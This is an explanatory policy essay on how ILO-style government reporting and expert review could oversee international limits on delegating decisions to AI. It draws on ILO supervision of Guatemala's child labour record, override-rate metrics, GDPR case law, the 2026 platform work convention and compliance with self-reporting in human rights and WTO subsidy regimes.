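# Reporting and expert review as a way to oversee international limits on delegating decisions to AI

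## What is being limited, and how reporting and review works

Under reporting and review, governments report at intervals on how they apply an international agreement, and a separate body assesses the reports but has no power to inspect or coerce. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 and now a United Nations agency, runs the oldest such system. Governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations all have votes in the ILO. The system covers subjects such as child labour, forced labour and the right to form a union.

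States could try the same method on newer limits, those on which decisions people may hand over to AI systems. These handovers are hard to oversee because they mostly happen out of sight, inside offices and firms, and grow in small steps.

### What counts as delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system settle a matter that a person or institution used to decide, whether or not a person still formally signs off. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office used to read each disability claim. Now a model scores the claims and drafts the refusals, and a caseworker approves several hundred a day. The model settles the claims, even though she signs every letter. A delivery platform would also be delegating if its software flagged a courier for fraud and closed the account, and no employee looked at the case unless the courier appealed. A research council could delegate even less visibly by asking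 an AI system to rank grant proposals and then funding them in order until the money runs out.

All of these arrangements lack effective human control, which exists when a person has the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different decision from the AI's, and sometimes does. The last condition is a problem because an official who always agrees with the system may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the system may always be right, and the record of approvals looks the same either way.

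### Why small handovers might add up

In many countries a court or an ombudsman can already correct a wrongful refusal, one claimant at a time. The case for limiting delegation itself rests on a larger worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep large institutions roughly in line with their wishes by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work those institutions need. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them at least somewhat content. If AI systems come to do most of the work, governments will no longer depend on people in this way, and votes and strikes will also lose much of their force.

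Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can continue even while each AI system does what its owner specified. The benefits office clears its backlog, and the research council saves its reviewers some evening work. Each handover is reasonable on its own, but nobody ever decides how much to hand over in total.

This argument is not based on measurement, and its best historical support comes from states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less accountable to them. These cases make it plausible that people lose influence when a state depends on them less. They are little help in predicting how fast influence would fade, or whether people would notice and take decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a related objection that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people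 may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The objection is fair, and it implies that an agreement that counts the decisions handed to AI should also protect the means of taking them back.

Limits on delegating decisions to AI would need an international agreement because firms and states compete. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to firms that do not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. If only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose populations have the least say. They add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that companies may delegate decisions to AI regardless of the law. They therefore expect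 such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

The competitive pressure to delegate varies with the kind of decision. A country that keeps caseworkers deciding disability claims spends more on salaries and decides claims more slowly, but it does not obviously lose anything to a rival. It might lose a good deal if it requires people to stay in charge of companies' investments or laboratories' choice of research. The case for acting jointly therefore looks weakest for disability claims and strongest for research budgets, where outsiders are also least likely to notice who or what is making the decisions.

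The ILO's founders reasoned in much the same way about wages and hours. The preamble to the ILO's constitution describes a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour as an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs (van Thiel, 2025, *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*). Scholars read the passage partly as a warning about countries cutting labour standards to win trade.

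### What states had agreed by late 2026

No treaty sets general limits on which decisions governments or companies may delegate to AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets broad duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not list decisions that must stay with people. The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work covers only one kind of employment.

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, but after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate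 and coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, records no reply to it from Trump, and mentions no military agreement. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described something firmer. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. His full remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain more than one version of the commitment. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that both sides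 agreed no major operation should begin without human involvement.

These promises are quite different. An AI system that picked targets on its own, inside an operation that a general had ordered, would break the promise about "any military decisions" but might well satisfy the one about launching major operations. "Involved" also requires little, since an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is involved. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A reviewing body would need a text to compare conduct with, and so far the only source is a television interview.

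### One report from start to finish

Van Thiel traces how the ILO's procedure worked in one case, Guatemala's record under the Minimum Age Convention of 1973, which restricts child labour.

An ILO convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Guatemala ratified this one in 1990 and first reported on it in 1994. Ratification commits a government to apply the convention in law and in practice and to keep reporting on how it does so. Van Thiel gives the reporting interval as three years for the conventions the ILO treats as fundamental, but the ILO has changed its schedule several times.

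The government writes its report by answering a questionnaire on national legislation, court decisions, the work of labour inspectors, and the role of employers' and workers' organisations (Romano 1996, *The ILO System of Supervision and Compliance Control*). A government can leave out any law or practice that would embarrass it. To counter this, the ILO requires governments to send copies of their reports to national unions and employers' organisations, which may then comment, either through the government or directly to the ILO. In 1995 the ILO received 159 such comments, 121 of them from workers' organisations.

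Reports and comments then go to the Committee of Experts, 20 independent jurists who serve in a personal capacity. The committee meets once a year in closed session, with no government, union or employer present. Beforehand, ILO officials (about 40 when Romano was writing) read the reports and draft comments wherever national law or practice seems to depart from the convention. The experts then accept or change the drafts. The committee's technical questions and requests for more information are called "direct requests" and go to the government without appearing in the committee's annual report. Its comments on how the state applies the convention are called "observations" and are published in that report.

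The experts have commented on almost every report from Guatemala. On legal questions, they slowly got results. They asked several times whether a government decision allowing children over 13 to carry loads was still in force, and established only in 2018 that it was. By 2022 they had welcomed decisions raising the minimum working age to 15.

Practice was harder to assess. According to the experts' 2018 observation, labour inspections in sectors with known violations fell from 6,686 in 2015 to 1,734 in 2017, and the cases of child labour they found fell from 85 to 26. Inspectors found one case for every 79 inspections in 2015 and one for every 67 in 2017, so the drop in cases reflects fewer inspections and is not evidence that fewer children were working. In 2022 the experts asked Guatemala to investigate why its inspectors were finding so few cases when a 2018 national employment survey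 had counted many children under 14 at work.

The experts' report goes to the annual International Labour Conference and its Conference Committee, where governments, employers and workers meet in public. The committee had some 200 members in the mid-1990s. It selects some of the experts' observations and invites the governments concerned to respond. In its conclusions, it can recommend changes in law or practice, an ILO mission to the country, or technical help. The committee adds political pressure to the experts' legal assessment, and some governments resent that pressure a good deal. Most cases never reach this stage because the committee concentrates on the harder ones. In 2007, it held a discussion with Guatemala over the convention on collective bargaining.

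Then the government writes its next report, which should answer the questions left over from the last one, and the process starts again.

Van Thiel finds that Guatemala has always reported, though sometimes late, and that its law has improved, but that the country still does not fully comply in practice. In early 2020, thirty years after ratification, the television journalist Antony Barnett visited seven Guatemalan coffee farms linked to Starbucks and five linked to Nespresso, and found children working on all of them. The experts had already written that a significant number of children under the minimum age were working, and had urged the government to strengthen its inspectorate. They knew the rough situation nationwide but could not tell what was happening on a given farm, and they could not make the government act faster.

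### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists distinguish two ways of catching violations, which Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named in a 1984 article on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a "police patrol", the monitor checks a sample of conduct whether or not anybody has complained. With a "fire alarm", the monitor waits for people harmed by a violation to report it. Fire alarms take less work for the monitor and direct its attention to harms that somebody cares about, but they do not work when nobody knows that a violation has occurred.

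The ILO uses both patrols and alarms. Regular reporting is a patrol, since every state that has ratified a convention is reviewed on schedule. It is an unusual patrol because the monitor relies heavily on the government's own account. Comments from unions and employers serve as a small alarm within the reporting process.

The ILO's complaint procedures are true alarms. A union or an employers' organisation can make a "representation" that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the same convention, or a delegate to the Conference, can file a formal complaint. In grave cases the ILO's executive council, the Governing Body, may then appoint a commission of inquiry, which it has done only about fifteen times. By far the most used alarm is a separate committee on freedom of association, which received 3,417 complaints from unions and employers between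 1951 and 2021.

The explanation Romano reports for that volume is that these complaints usually concern the survival of the organisation that brings them, and many are about trade unionists in prison. The people complaining know what happened to them and who did it, they belong to an organisation with standing to complain, and they badly want a remedy.

Delegation to AI rarely produces complainants like that. The courier comes closest, because the loss of the account is immediate and a union may take up the case. The person refused a benefit knows about the refusal but may not know that a model produced it, particularly if the letter has a caseworker's name on it. The research budget may produce no complainant at all. Some fields receive a little less money each year than they would have under human reviewers, and no applicant can show that the ranking method was the reason. Oversight that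 depended on complaints would therefore mostly detect cases like the courier's.

### An earlier attempt to borrow the system

Romano had found a similar problem with environmental treaties. The study was for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria, while governments were designing a procedure for questions about compliance with the UN climate convention. Environmental treaties typically contained formal procedures for settling disputes between states, but states never used them. No single country had much reason to pursue another, because the damage was cumulative and hard to prove and the benefits of compliance were spread over many countries. Few had records clean enough to risk a counterclaim. The ILO looked worth copying because routine review does not need an injured party to start it.

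Romano thought that environmental agreements could adopt much of the ILO's supervisory machinery. They could regularly review national reports, provided they also had a procedure for following up the problems the reports revealed. They could give the technical work to a small committee chosen for competence and leave the political decisions to a larger body. One supervisory system could serve a group of related commitments, supported by a capable secretariat and technical help for states that struggled to comply. Romano also advised starting modestly and leaving room to grow, since the ILO had added its more confrontational procedures only as its members gained confidence in supervision.

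Unions and employers have full tripartite standing in ILO supervision because they have an equal part in writing the conventions. Environmental groups had no comparable place in environmental treaties, and Romano concluded that this lesson could "hardly be applied" to them. Romano also judged that without unions and employers the ILO's system would probably be close to ineffective. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the ILO, because the rest of the system depends on the part that is hardest to move. An agreement on AI delegation would face the same gap unless its drafters gave somebody the unions' role from the start.

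The evidence that ILO supervision works is only suggestive. Between 1964 and 1995, the ILO's supervisory bodies themselves counted 2,107 "cases of progress," in which a state changed its law or practice to meet a convention after they had commented. Romano acknowledges that too many other influences were at work to isolate the effect of supervision, so nobody knows how many of those changes would have happened anyway.

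Romano worried more about speed. A formal complaint took three years on average from filing to disposal. Every year from 1975 to 1990, the Governing Body pressed Chile to amend its laws on freedom of association. Romano counted such patience among the ILO's strongest weapons, and it may be for human rights, since a law that violates a convention can still be repealed fifteen years later. But environmental damage accumulates while reviewers keep pressing, and delegation seems closer to the environmental case. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and individuals have less reason to develop a skill they expect AI to take over. After fifteen years, there may therefore be few caseworkers left who know how to decide a claim.

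Any part of the ILO's machinery that states might borrow for limits on delegation therefore has to enable the people who run it to find out about practices that outsiders cannot see, and to notice a gradual change while it is still reversible.

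## What a state would have to report

The ILO's experts could tell that Guatemala was finding fewer child labour cases because it was inspecting less, since they had separate figures for inspections and cases. Reviewers of an agreement on AI delegation would need similar figures. If a government reported only that people remain in control of important decisions, reviewers could not tell whether that control had increased or decreased since its last report.

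Arms control had an easier start because weapons are physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a problem inspectors faced under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25, but the two looked identical from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron signatures, which trained people could measure and check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI systems. Delegation may be harder still to check, because it depends on how an office uses a system as well as on the system itself. For example, one office might use a model to advise its caseworkers while another uses the same model to replace them.

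### What a government could count

A state could most easily count the AI systems it uses. Purchasing departments know what they have bought, and some governments already publish registers of their algorithms. But this count doesn't measure how much decision-making a state has delegated, because a system that sorts a museum's mail counts the same as one that scores every disability claim in the country.

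Counting the organisations that use AI has a similar weakness. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a blog post on labour law, cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms with at least one algorithmic tool for managing staff, such as software that allocates tasks or monitors working time, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries. The US figure is already so high that it would barely change even if firms handed over ten times as many decisions in the next five years.

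A government could instead count the decisions that AI systems settle. This captures the difference between the museum and the benefits office, but somebody has to define what counts as one decision. A disability claim might involve one (pay or refuse) or four (eligibility, the weekly rate, the date of the next review, and whether to alert the fraud team). A count also ignores how much each decision matters. A delivery platform that assigns one order a second would report about 31 million decisions a year, and a ministry that lets a model choose which hospital to close would report one. Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to delegation. If a recession doubles the number of claims and AI settles the same share of them as before, the count doubles.

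Dividing by all the decisions in a field solves the recession problem. Reviewers could compare the share of disability claims that AI settles from one year to the next, provided the agency did not change which claims it counts by moving its automated work to a contractor. The share still misses decisions that AI influences at an earlier stage. Suppose a research council's AI system ranks 2,000 proposals and a panel of scientists votes on the top 100. The panel makes every award, but the ranking has already eliminated 95% of the proposals. A simpler way for a government to get a low figure is to credit each decision to the person who signs it, even when an AI system proposed the outcome. If it does this for every claim, it can report that AI settles none.

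The last candidate is the share of decisions in which a person changes the outcome the AI proposed. It comes closest to measuring effective human control, which requires that people sometimes depart from the AI. An agency can calculate it only if it stores each proposal separately from the final decision. Even then, the figure leaves out cases in which the AI proposes nothing and only summarises the file. If the summary omits a hospital letter, the caseworker decides on incomplete information, but the log records a purely human decision. Managers can also manipulate the figure, for example by telling caseworkers to alter a few payment dates.

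For each field, a sensible report would probably give the share of decisions in which AI proposes an outcome and the share in which people change that outcome. Reviewers would use the list of systems mainly as an index, so they could ask about fields the government had left out.

### How often people overrule an algorithm

Researchers have studied overrides closely in American courts, where some judges see a score estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the first randomised field trial of such a score, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group, which had no score.

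The 70% figure counts a judge as following a recommendation to release even if the judge was going to release the defendant anyway, so it doesn't measure how many cases the algorithm settled. Comparison with the control group suggests that the score made little difference overall. Laboratory studies can measure influence more directly by recording whether people change their minds when they see the advice. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that the review cites, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases.

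Three of the review's field studies report frequent overrides, and the evidence so far does not suggest that judges use the scores as a shortcut. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, the score's recommendations lost influence over time. This counts against the assumption that human sign-off always turns into rubber-stamping.

The finding may not extend far beyond judges. The good studies cover a few tools, mostly in US settings, and most of those tools are older statistical scores, which are very different from a language model that drafts a reasoned refusal. Judges also have the authority to disagree with a tool and are used to making the final decision.

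From 2014, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes a questionnaire with fixed answers (22 of them for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work) and rules that made it difficult for clerks to change a person's category. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that clerks changed it in fewer than one case in a hundred. Poland has since scrapped the system. A national average that combined Polish judges with job centre clerks would not have accurately described either group.

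Setting a minimum override rate in a treaty would be unwise, because overrides do not always improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. When judges in Virginia departed from a risk score, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. States could also easily meet a quota by changing decisions at random.

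### Token review under European data protection law

European law has dealt for several years with the difference between signing a decision and making it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which gives an employer or a bank a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Wolters Kluwer points out that this person's involvement may take a decision outside Article 22 even if the algorithm's recommendation influenced it considerably.

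The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have since applied similar reasoning. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores and passes them to banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the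 German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

That last fact is roughly the share of decisions in which a person changes the outcome, so judges have already found the measure useful. But they have not set a threshold. "Almost all" was enough in the SCHUFA case, and nobody knows whether 90% would have been. The rulings depended on individuals who knew that a company had refused or dismissed them and were willing to sue. If a state had to report the figure routinely, reviewers would have the same evidence without waiting for a lawsuit.

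### The ILO's convention on platform work

The closest existing treaty text is ILO Convention No. 193, which the International Labour Conference adopted on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). The United States voted against it (Littler, *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*).

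As of July 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed no date of entry into force for the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two states ratify them, so this one is unlikely to bind any state before mid-2027.

It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, whether they deliver meals or do online tasks at home, and whether the platform treats them as employees or self-employed. It does not cover websites that only carry job advertisements.

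In the earlier example, a platform's software closed a courier's account for suspected fraud. Under Article 13, the platform must tell her, before she starts work, that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions about it. It must also tell her how far those systems affect her working conditions and access to work. Her representatives are entitled to the same information. Once the account is closed, Article 15 lets her request a written explanation and, "as appropriate", a review.

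A courier whose account stays open but who suddenly receives fewer orders has weaker rights than one whose account is suspended. She can ask for an explanation if the decision is significant and harms her access to work, but the right to review covers only decisions that withhold money due to her, suspend or deactivate her account, or end her engagement. De Stefano would narrow this gap by reading "suspension" in Article 17, which bans suspensions on unlawful grounds, to include quietly blocking a worker's access to tasks.

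Article 15 also requires platforms to have "appropriate human involvement" in providing explanations and reviews. De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. This reading is reasonable, since having the same software recheck the same data would hardly count as a review. But De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may well prefer a less demanding reading. The two sides' spokespersons negotiated the article behind closed doors, leaving few records that might settle which reading is right.

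Governments will have to decide in national law which measures are "appropriate", which decisions are significant, how long a platform may take to reply and how the rules differ for the self-employed. Article 15 applies only where an automated system "generated" the decision. As under the GDPR, a platform might argue that an employee who clicked "approve" generated it instead.

The convention is a poor template for a limit on delegation, because it lets platforms delegate as much as they like so long as workers can find out about some of the results and object to them. It also requires platforms to make disclosures to workers, but none of its articles on automated systems requires anyone to add those disclosures up. A government could require this fairly easily in its national law by having each platform report how many accounts its systems closed, how many workers asked for a review and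 how many closures a person reversed. The review and reversal figures would still cover only workers who asked, and workers who can use another platform may not bother.

### The Council of Europe's reporting duty

The Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI comes closer to a general reporting system. Article 24 requires each state to report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The report must give details of "the activities undertaken" to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. A government could satisfy this by listing its new laws, guidelines and training courses. It would not have to disclose how many decisions AI systems influence, or how often officials disagree with the systems.

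The reporting format is still open, and this may be the best opportunity to get the figures. Article 24 leaves the format to the Conference of the Parties, where the member governments meet, so they could add a table of override rates without amending the treaty. However, the governments would be writing the questions they have to answer, and the convention creates no international committee of independent experts to press them for better answers. It does require each party to have an independent oversight body at home.

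Reports on private companies may be especially hard to compare, because each party can choose between applying the convention's principles to companies directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

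None of these duties has taken effect. By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more ratifications followed in January 2027, the first reports would not be due until 2029.

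### A model report

A useful report can fit on one page. The agency below and all its figures are invented. The agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and an AI system reads each claim and proposes an outcome.

| Disability claims, annual report | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claims decided | 100,000 |
| Decisions signed by a caseworker | 100,000 (100%) |
| Claims in which the AI proposed an outcome | 100,000 (100%) |
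| AI proposals that stood | 99,400 (99.4%) |
| Proposals to pay that a caseworker changed to a refusal | 480 of 70,000 (0.7%) |
| Proposals to refuse that a caseworker changed to a payment | 120 of 30,000 (0.4%) |
| Full-time caseworkers deciding claims | 2 (60 before the AI system) |
| Average time a caseworker had a file open | 110 seconds |
| Refusals overturned on appeal | 900 of 3,000 appeals |
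| Blind sample: caseworkers who had not seen the proposal reached a different outcome | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Planted errors: wrong proposals that caseworkers caught | 46 of 200 (23%) |

The minister responsible can truthfully write that a human decides every case, while a union can truthfully reply that the AI's proposal stands in 99.4% of cases. If the questionnaire covered only who signs the decisions, the state would not have to report that figure.

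The 99.4% agreement rate could mean that caseworkers are rubber-stamping the AI's decisions or that the AI is right. The staffing figures make the second explanation harder to believe, since each caseworker handles about 227 files a day and has less than two minutes for each, hardly enough to read a medical history. The appeal figures also suggest rubber-stamping, since 900 refusals were overturned on appeal, while caseworkers had stopped only 120 before the letters went out.

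The blind sample is better evidence. The agency gives 1,000 randomly chosen files to caseworkers who cannot see the AI's proposal and have enough time to read them. They reach a different outcome from the AI in 8% of cases, compared with 0.6% in the normal process. The proposal and the lack of time together therefore change the result in at least 7.4% of claims, or about 7,400 a year. With a sample of this size, the true number is probably between 5,700 and 9,100. If the blind caseworkers had disagreed with the AI in only 0.7% of cases, the high approval rate would mostly have reflected genuine agreement.

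The 7,400 changed results may not all be mistakes. Two caseworkers reading the same file will sometimes disagree, and an AI system may be more consistent than either. *Man and machine* describes a study of bail decisions in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In their simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. A government might reasonably decide that such gains are worth some loss of human control, and the blind sample would at least show how much control the government was giving up.

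Planted errors test whether caseworkers can catch the AI's mistakes. A caseworker who agrees with good proposals and catches bad ones is still in control, even if she rarely disagrees. The invented agency slipped 200 deliberately faulty proposals into the normal queue, left them out of the totals and corrected them before any letter went out. Its caseworkers caught fewer than a quarter of the faulty proposals.

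Both tests cost money, and the agency would be testing itself. It could plant easy errors or warn its staff that a test was coming. Even so, to hide the problem it would have to falsify a specific number, which is riskier than writing a vague paragraph about human oversight.

### Is there a line between a tool and a delegate?

A sceptic could object that there is no neutral way to distinguish delegating a decision to AI from using a tool. Calculators do sums that clerks used to do by hand, and nobody wants to report calculators. A search engine influences which precedents a lawyer reads. A system that summarises a file, one that ranks the options and one that recommends an option differ only in degree. Where negotiators draw the line will determine which countries and industries have to report, and each government will want a line that exempts its own practices.

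The Council of Europe faced this difficulty in its AI convention and left governments to resolve it. The convention gives people the information they need to contest decisions that AI has "made or substantially informed". The *Explanatory Report* (2024) leaves each party to define "substantially informed", consistently with its human rights obligations, and to judge whether a system affects human rights significantly enough for the new duties on remedies to apply. If two countries ran identical benefits systems, one might have to treat its system as shaping decisions while the other did not.

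The objection is correct that no natural boundary exists, but agreements fairly often work without one. The ILO's Minimum Age Convention sets 15 as the general minimum age for work, with a lower age for some poorer countries. That number is somewhat arbitrary, but reviewers can still check compliance with it. Negotiators could likewise agree that a field becomes reportable once AI proposes the outcome in, say, a tenth of its decisions. This threshold would exempt the calculator and include the benefits agency, although governments would still argue about what counts as a proposal.

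Measuring influence instead would avoid some of that argument, but a rule that treated all influence as delegation would discourage helpful uses of AI. *Better Together* (2025), for example, reports a field experiment in child protection involving 4,681 cases. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams deciding which reports to investigate could consult an algorithm alongside their usual information. Disparities in child harm by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status fell by half. The algorithm evidently had a large influence, yet the teams were free to ignore it and made the final decisions themselves. The planted errors help distinguish people whom a system has helped from people who can no longer correct it.

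These tests work only where an office makes many similar decisions. An agency can withhold the AI's recommendation from its staff in 1,000 disability claims, and a research council could have people alone rank some of its funding proposals. A company that asks an AI system whether to build a factory makes that decision once, so it has no comparable cases to sample. For decisions like these the sceptic is largely right, and a state could report little more than who took part and what they had read.

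## What governments disclose about themselves

The benefits agency's page of figures is useful only if its government submits it, reports on its other agencies too, and leaves in the embarrassing figures. Governments have filed self-reports (their own accounts of how they apply an agreement) on labour, human rights and trade for decades, and some have begun to publish lists of the AI systems they use, but their record on both is not encouraging.

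### Reports that never arrive

A government that joins the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining and at least every four years thereafter. A committee of experts then questions its representatives in person. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that 25 of the convention's 162 parties had never sent a first report by the end of 2017, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had at least one later report overdue, so nearly four in ten parties were behind.

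More recent figures for the UN convention on racial discrimination, which requires a report every two years, are no better. The United Nations' *Status of submission of reports by States Parties under article 9 (1)* (2025) lists the reports outstanding in September 2025. Liberia had owed its first report since 1977. Rich countries were late too: Australia's report had been due since 2020, Canada's since 2021 and Japan's since 2023. Even a government that reports on time may wait years for a response. Spain sent its report in 2020, the year it was due, and the committee had still not considered it five years later.

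Governments that fall behind on their reports often catch up with a single document. In 2019 Afghanistan sent a combined report in place of fifteen separate ones, the earliest of which had been due in 1986. This may do little harm when reviewers mainly want to know what the law says now, but reviewers of delegation to AI also need to know what happened in the years between. If the benefits agency reported once a decade, reviewers would learn that it had gone from 60 caseworkers to two, but not when the cuts came or whether anybody could still have reversed them.

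The ILO warns governments that if they do not send a report, the Committee of Experts will tell the International Labour Conference, where delegates may raise the failure, and will repeat any comments the government has not answered. The government must also file an extra report the following year, which means more work for a ministry that failed to report only because it was short of staff.

The ILO is now trying to reduce the work of reporting. From 2027 it will replace separate reports on each convention with one online form for each of 15 subjects, such as child labour or wages, according to the ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026). A government will complete only the parts about conventions it has ratified. The ILO suspended most regular reporting in 2026 to prepare for the change, so it is not yet known whether more governments will reply.

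In a study of reporting on torture, Creamer and Simmons found no correlation between whether a government reported and how well it had respected rights beforehand. Reviewers of an agreement on delegating decisions to AI should therefore be slow to treat a missing report as a sign of violations, or a punctual one as a sign of compliance.

### Which governments report candidly

A government's type predicts what its report contains better than it predicts whether the government reports at all. According to Creamer and Simmons, democracies generally admit shortcomings in their reports to the torture committee and respond to its concerns. Argentina's 2002 report, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome. Autocracies also report, but they often whitewash their records.

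New democracies are much less likely to report than other governments, yet their reports tend to be exceptionally good. Creamer and Simmons tentatively suggest that the reports' likely readers explain this. A new democracy often has campaign groups that will examine its report closely, so it waits until it can face the consequences. Citizens of an autocracy expect the report to hide the government's failings and may not know that it exists, so an evasive report does the government little harm.

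If that explanation is right, publicly ranking governments by how promptly they report would be a mistake. It would reward an autocracy for sending a flattering page on time and embarrass a new democracy that was late because it was preparing an honest report.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, note that states that submit reports on torture have submitted better ones over time. They also credit repeated review with modest improvements in how states behave, though these depend on what experts and campaigners do with the reports.

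Governments don't advertise torture, but many ministers advertise their use of AI because it sounds modern and promises savings. This difference probably affects how candid governments are in their reports. A government that promotes its use of AI may gladly report how many systems it has bought, but it will be less keen to report how little human review the decisions get, for example that two caseworkers approve 100,000 claims a year.

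### Subsidies as a closer comparison

Subsidies are a better guide than torture to how governments would report on delegation, because they can give a country a commercial advantage over its neighbours, which torture does not. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require every member to notify the others, every two years, of subsidies aimed at particular firms or industries. A government that reports a subsidy may give a rival evidence for a trade complaint. It can also omit one quite easily, since few people abroad will have heard of a provincial grant or a tax break for one industry.

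WTO members' 2025 subsidy notifications were due by 30 June of that year. Sixteen months later, 73 members had submitted theirs and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The submission rate has fallen from 77% for the 1995 round to 44% for 2025, and both figures include members that wrote only to say they had nothing to declare. Part of the decline may be because many poorer countries have joined the WTO since 1995.

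Waiting longer doesn't bring in many more notifications. ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) reported that 80 WTO members, almost half the membership, still owed their 2021 subsidy notifications in April 2026, nearly five years after the deadline.

WTO members have asked for better statistics on reporting, and the organisation's staff will prepare an annual analysis of submission rates and timeliness across 92 reporting requirements, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). This should make late reports easier to spot, but incomplete ones would still count as submitted.

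Incomplete reporting is the bigger worry with the largest traders. China is the best-documented example, although much of the documentation comes from a rival. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025), China joined the WTO in 2001 but did not notify its subsidies until 2006. Its first three notifications left out central government support for steel and aluminium. They also listed no provincial or local subsidies, even though the United States had successfully challenged scores of them in WTO disputes. China listed some local programmes in 2016, but it had already ended many of these after the United States challenged them.

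The number of entries was a poor guide to openness. China listed about 500 programmes in 2019 and a little over 150 in 2023. The Department of Commerce complained that both lists included programmes China had no need to report and omitted important ones. A government could pad a register of AI systems in the same way, with entries such as spam filters and mail-sorting software.

The United States is hardly neutral, since China complains in turn that American support for clean energy and semiconductors is discriminatory and breaks WTO rules. The United States replies that the support is lawful and that it has been open about it. Bown and Hillman (2019), who blame the system more than any one country, also conclude that subsidy notification "does not work", since many countries ignore it or report late.

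### When rivals report the omissions

WTO members can also report one another's subsidies, a practice trade lawyers call counter-notification. A member that thinks another has left out a subsidy first raises it with that government. If the government still doesn't report it promptly, the member that raised it can bring it to the WTO's subsidies committee.

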